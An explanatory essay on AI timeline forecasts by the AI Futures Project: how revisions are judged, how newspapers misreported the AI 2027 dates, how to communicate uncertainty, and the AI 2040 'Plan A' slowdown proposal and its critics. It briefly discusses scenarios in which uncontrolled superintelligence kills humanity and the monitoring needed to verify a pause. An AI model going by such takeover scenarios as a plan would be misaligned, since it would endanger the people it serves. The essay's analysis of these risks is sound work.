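Now suppose a forecaster goes from 40% to 15% and then to 50%. The movement is 0.25² + 0.35² = 0.185, while the uncertainty rises slightly, from 0.24 to 0.25. The forecaster has changed their mind a great deal without becoming any more certain of the answer. Over many questions, a pattern like this would show that they were overreacting to news. Too little movement would suggest that they were clinging to old opinions.

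A single series can't show either, because the two sides are equal only on average. Good evidence sometimes points one way and then the other. Rational forecasters who start at 40% have at most a 71% chance of ever falling to 15% (0.6 / 0.85), and from there at most a 30% chance of ever climbing back to 50% (0.15 / 0.5). Up to about one in five of them could therefore make the whole swing. A swing like this is unusual enough to question, but it can happen far too often to prove that the forecaster made a mistake.

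The published figures allow only a small part of the test. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog noticed in August 2026 that Kokotajlo had lowered his probability of AGI by the end of 2027 from 25% to 23%. In November, the team gave 35–65%. Depending on where Kokotajlo's estimate fell in that range, it rose by 12 to 42 points. That adds 0.014 to 0.18 to the movement, while his uncertainty also increased. The change could reflect either an overreaction or a rational response to real news.

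Kokotajlo's August update also shows why "timelines got shorter" can mislead. He moved his date for the Automated Coder earlier but lowered his chance of AGI by the end of 2027. One likely cause of the lower chance is that the model had begun to include the time a company needs to retrain its AI before using a new method, which makes a very fast take-off less likely.

Uncertainty about what the dates assumed also weakens the record. In August, the team admitted that it hadn't made clear whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Its supplements implied that they did, but some of the forecasters had been assuming that they didn't. Part of any change between two forecasts might therefore come from a change in this assumption.

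The reasons for each revision are more informative than its size. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved in November because of new measurements from inside a leading company, which is what responsive forecasters should do. Lifland's move to 2035 is harder to defend because it depended heavily on a new model that underestimated how soon AI would speed up research. A reasonable change of method could move his dates by years. But he published them with wide ranges, and when a forecast gives a large chance to both 2028 and 2045, a little new evidence can move its median a long way.

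To run the test properly, the team could publish every quarter its probabilities that the same 20 or 30 events will happen by the same deadlines. Even then, one piece of news would change many of the probabilities at once, so 30 questions would provide much less evidence than 30 independent ones.

### A delayed doomsday

On 6 January 2026, a week after the AI Futures Model appeared, the Guardian ran the headline *Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. It reported that Kokotajlo and his co-authors now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and superintelligence in 2034. The Independent ran a similar story about a "doom timeline", headlined *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*.

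The old date came from the scenario and was roughly the team's most likely year, while the new one came from a model. A fair comparison uses the same forecaster, milestone and statistic for both dates.

| What is compared | Old date | New date | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence: the scenario against the new model | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years |
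| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3.5 years |

Kokotajlo and Lifland had moved their dates later by years, but newspapers greatly overstated the delay and attributed the new date to the wrong person. In a post correcting the reports, the AI Futures Project explained that the model's website opened with Lifland's inputs, while the articles presented the result as Kokotajlo's view. The result wasn't Lifland's median either, because the site had set every input to its median and run the model once. This can give a different date from the median of thousands of runs with varying inputs, just as the medians of several stages don't add up to the median of the whole.

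The worst version came from the business magazine Inc., whose article *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) claimed that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027. Humanity survives 2027 in both of the scenario's endings, and dies in 2030 in one of them.

The Guardian's article was more careful than its headline. It said that 2027 was a "most likely" guess and quoted Kokotajlo's remark that the team's timelines "were longer than 2027 when we published". A reader could have worked out from this remark that the headline compared two different things. But the article said only that *some* of the team had later dates in mind, when all the authors thought superhuman AI would more likely than not come after 2027.

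The team accepted part of the blame. It conceded that the comparison was "tricky since we didn't report our new mode or old medians very prominently", and noted that other readers had been confused too. Its November note on the scenario's front page hadn't prevented the confusion. The team changed the website to open with Kokotajlo's inputs. The critic who had predicted that the title would discredit the warning was right sooner than expected, because people were treating the forecast as a failed prophecy a year before the date arrived.

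### Stating uncertainty so that people understand it

Authors sometimes leave out ranges because they fear losing readers' trust. In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 5,780 participants in total, including readers of the BBC News website. They gave people facts such as unemployment figures, sometimes with a numerical range and sometimes with only a verbal warning that the true figure might be higher or lower. The range reduced trust in the number and its source only slightly, while the verbal warning reduced trust more.

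These experiments concerned facts about the present, such as an unemployment figure that might be uncertain by a few per cent. Lifland's August range for the Automated Coder ran from 2027 to 2070, and people may react differently to a range that wide. Still, the result counts against replacing numbers with a general statement that everything is very uncertain, which was roughly what the first version of the *AI 2027* front page relied on.

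People can agree on the wording of a forecast while meaning very different odds. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who was in charge of such estimates, meant a chance of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Kent later called such phrases "words of estimative probability", and a reader of the AI Futures Project's correction used the same term when suggesting that the team word its forecasts more consistently.

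American intelligence agencies now attach numbers to their words, and so does the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), but they use different scales.

| Phrase | US intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |

Defining probability words on a scale in an appendix isn't enough to make readers understand them as intended. David Budescu and colleagues tested the IPCC's probability phrases on people in 24 countries, who read them as meaning probabilities closer to 50% than the scientists intended. People came closer to the intended meaning when the number appeared beside the phrase.

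In the November forecast, the team wrote that a superhuman AI researcher would "likely" arrive in 2027. An intelligence analyst might read that as 60% and a climate scientist as 90%. The team's "35–65%" for AGI before 2028 is better, but the range presumably reflects differences between the team members' estimates rather than one person's margin of error.

Both professions also separate how probable something is from how good the evidence is. A forecaster might give a 50% chance both to a coin landing heads and to AGI arriving by 2028, but a single report could change the AGI estimate, while the coin estimate would change only with evidence that the coin was biased. The team's dates moved by several years in each direction over one year, so it would be useful for the team to say that it expects its estimate to change a lot.

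A clear forecast needs at least a milestone, a median, a range and a condition. The Guardian's headline had none of them. For a newspaper, "AI forecaster moves his even-odds date for human-level AI from 2028 to 2030" is short enough and true. The full version needs a few sentences, and in January nobody could have written it, because the team hadn't settled on the condition. By August it was possible:

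If companies develop AI as fast as technically feasible, Kokotajlo gives even odds that by November 2027 a leading AI company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. He puts the chance at 10% by January 2027 and 90% by April 2030. His colleague Lifland gives even odds by January 2030, with a range from June 2027 to October 2070.

Including Lifland's forecast matters because Kokotajlo's range alone looks fairly narrow. Lifland, a co-author with the same data, thought there was a 10% chance that the event wouldn't happen until after 2070.

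The conditions attached to a forecast are the easiest part to lose when it is reported. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, told The Independent that *if* people don't work out how to make AI safe, it "could potentially be the last technology humanity ever builds". He called the probability and the timing open questions. The newspaper based its headline on his "last technology" remark but left out the condition.

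### More scenarios, later dates and interactive charts

Forecasters can write several scenarios to keep readers from fixing on one. For *AI Scenarios 2030*, the British government's science office identified six important uncertainties and combined them in different ways to produce five contrasting scenarios. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the Centre for Future Generations, has five main scenarios, which differ in whether AI automates its own research and whether one developer or many control it. Each scenario has two endings.

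When writers offer ten endings, readers can't easily mistake any one of them for a prediction, but they may treat all ten as equally likely or settle on whichever lies in the middle. A planner choosing between two policies needs to know whether the fast scenarios have a 5% or a 50% chance of happening. Writers can solve this by attaching a rough probability to each story, though critics can then attack those probabilities.

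A later date would have helped less than it seemed in January. If the team had set the story in 2030, as one reader suggested, the headlines about a delay would have been milder, but by November the team would have had to explain why it now expected the main event about three years before the date in the title. The mistake was to let any single year stand for the forecast. A title without a year would have avoided this, though it might also have attracted far fewer readers.

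Interactive charts let people see a whole distribution and change the assumptions they dislike, but they don't prevent misreadings. In the winter, several newspapers took the dates on the AI Futures Model's website for Kokotajlo's, although the site stated that they used Lifland's inputs. Most visitors will see only what appears first, so the opening screen should show a range from more than one forecaster instead of a single date.

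### *AI 2040*: a recommendation

The AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, has a different purpose. It describes what the team thinks governments should do. In the story, the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Kokotajlo told Axios that the extra time would let society prepare and solve more of the problems before superintelligence arrives.

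The plan, called Plan A, would ban the rapid, automated self-improvement that drives *AI 2027* and require companies to publish their research methods. Other companies and countries could catch up with the leaders. Either side could also have the other's new data centres destroyed if the deal broke down, so that neither could use the pause to prepare for a faster race. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the team estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

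The authors put the chance of something like this happening at only 5–20%. Such a low chance would be damaging for a prediction, but a recommendation should be judged by how much good the plan would do and whether people can make it more likely. Kokotajlo thinks the chance of catastrophe is about 15% even with the deal. If it is 55% without the deal, a campaign that raises the probability of a deal from 5% to 10% lowers the overall risk by two percentage points (5% × 40 points). Any harm from a failed or badly designed deal has to be subtracted from that benefit.

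Séb Krier, who has worked on AI policy for the British government, objected to the format itself. He argued that such stories mix description, prediction and recommendation, and that their detail "can create a false sense of coherence". He also compared the plan to a highly leveraged bet, because it combines disputed assumptions, such as explosive economic growth, and then recommends drastic measures based on them.

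*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* accepts part of the first criticism. Its authors wish they had separated the kinds of claim better and call the problem "an inherent difficulty of the format". They reject the idea that a detailed story can be made to support anything, saying that while writing the plan they often found that an idea they liked contradicted another part. They also think ordinary policy papers have a worse fault, which is that their writers can avoid saying anything definite about the future.

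Their experience shows that writing a story exposes some contradictions. But a consistent story can still rest on false assumptions, so this doesn't fully answer Krier. Readers can do the sorting that the authors regret not doing.

| Claim in *AI 2040* | Kind of claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Without government action, superintelligence arrives in 2030 | Prediction | Progress stalls, or goes much faster |
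| American leaders choose wisely throughout | Assumption made for the story | Nothing, since the authors don't predict it |
| China would accept the deal | Prediction, if the United States offers it | China rejects a serious offer |
| Governments should make the deal | Recommendation | A better plan, or costs the authors missed |

Readers are most likely to misjudge the third claim. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains that the team simply assumed America would act wisely but tried to make every other country behave as it really would. China's agreement is therefore a serious prediction. Krier thinks the authors barely explain why China would agree. They reply that China is losing the race and would prefer an enforced tie to defeat.

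Readers can also test the leverage criticism by removing an assumption and checking whether the recommendation still holds. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz judges that the plan would still work with much less dramatic economic effects. That seems right for the central argument, since the reason to slow down is the danger of uncontrolled AI, not the size of the economy. It is less true of the promised payments to citizens, which reach $1.6 million per person in 2035 in the story.

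Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, divides objections into those that accept the plan's aims but argue that it would fail to achieve them, and those based on different values. Krier's fear of state power belongs partly to the second kind. He thinks tools such as taps on data-centre networks would give governments the means of repression. The plan's authors answer that the American government can already see into those data centres if it wants to, and that the taps would let the public and other countries see too. Better forecasting could settle some objections of the first kind, but not how much government power people should accept in exchange for safety.

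### Do vivid scenarios make the race worse?

Marcus has argued that a vivid scenario like *AI 2027* can speed up the race it warns about. A politician who reads that the leading country will have superintelligence within two years, and that a rival is two months behind, may decide to hurry. There is some evidence for this, since the Guardian reports that J. D. Vance appeared to refer to *AI 2027* in May 2025 while discussing the AI arms race with China.

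That one interview doesn't show that the scenario changed his mind. American limits on chip exports to China began in 2022, and AI companies were competing hard before the scenario came out. By July 2026, Axios described the Trump administration as having just come to accept the idea of AI safety. The scenario may have contributed to that too, but this is equally hard to prove.

The effect probably depends on how much of the story a reader believes. Someone who believes both that superintelligence is near and that nobody knows how to control it has a strong reason to want everyone to slow down, since in the race ending the winner dies along with the loser. Someone who believes only that superintelligence is near has a strong reason to race. That claim has become more convincing since 2025, because people can see AI writing software, while the claim that nobody knows how to control superintelligence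 is still much harder to demonstrate. If readers divide this way, Marcus's worry is reasonable even though the story argues against racing.

Researchers could test this by randomly assigning officials to read the race ending, a plain summary of the same forecast, or nothing, and then asking them about export controls, AI spending and a treaty with China. If the story made officials more worried about losing to China than about losing control of AI, Marcus would have good evidence for his charge.

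Vivid scenarios also tend to show only the mistake of doing too little. In one story, Europe fails to act on AI and by 2031 must depend on America, turn to China or become irrelevant. Frederike, in *Europe 2031 is a bet, not a forecast*, shares the author's sense of urgency but points out that the story leaves out the consequences of acting on its premises if they were false. *AI 2027* does a little better, since one of its endings shows a slowdown, but neither ending shows a government that imposes drastic controls in 2027 and then finds that superintelligence was 20 years away.

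The opposite complaint is that qualifications obscure the warning. If every sentence comes with a range and a condition, a busy minister may remember only that the experts aren't sure. Kokotajlo and Lifland could fairly say that the careful supplements reached far fewer people than the scenario did. Barez disagrees with the scenario's timeline but still thinks it started important discussions.

This defence is flawed because uncertainty doesn't always weaken a warning. In August 2026, Lifland thought the Automated Coder would most likely come in the 2030s or later, yet he gave it a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027, ten months away. "A cautious forecaster sees a one in ten chance of this by next summer" is alarming and accurate. It would still have been accurate if nothing had happened by then, unlike a headline announcing the end of the world in April 2027.
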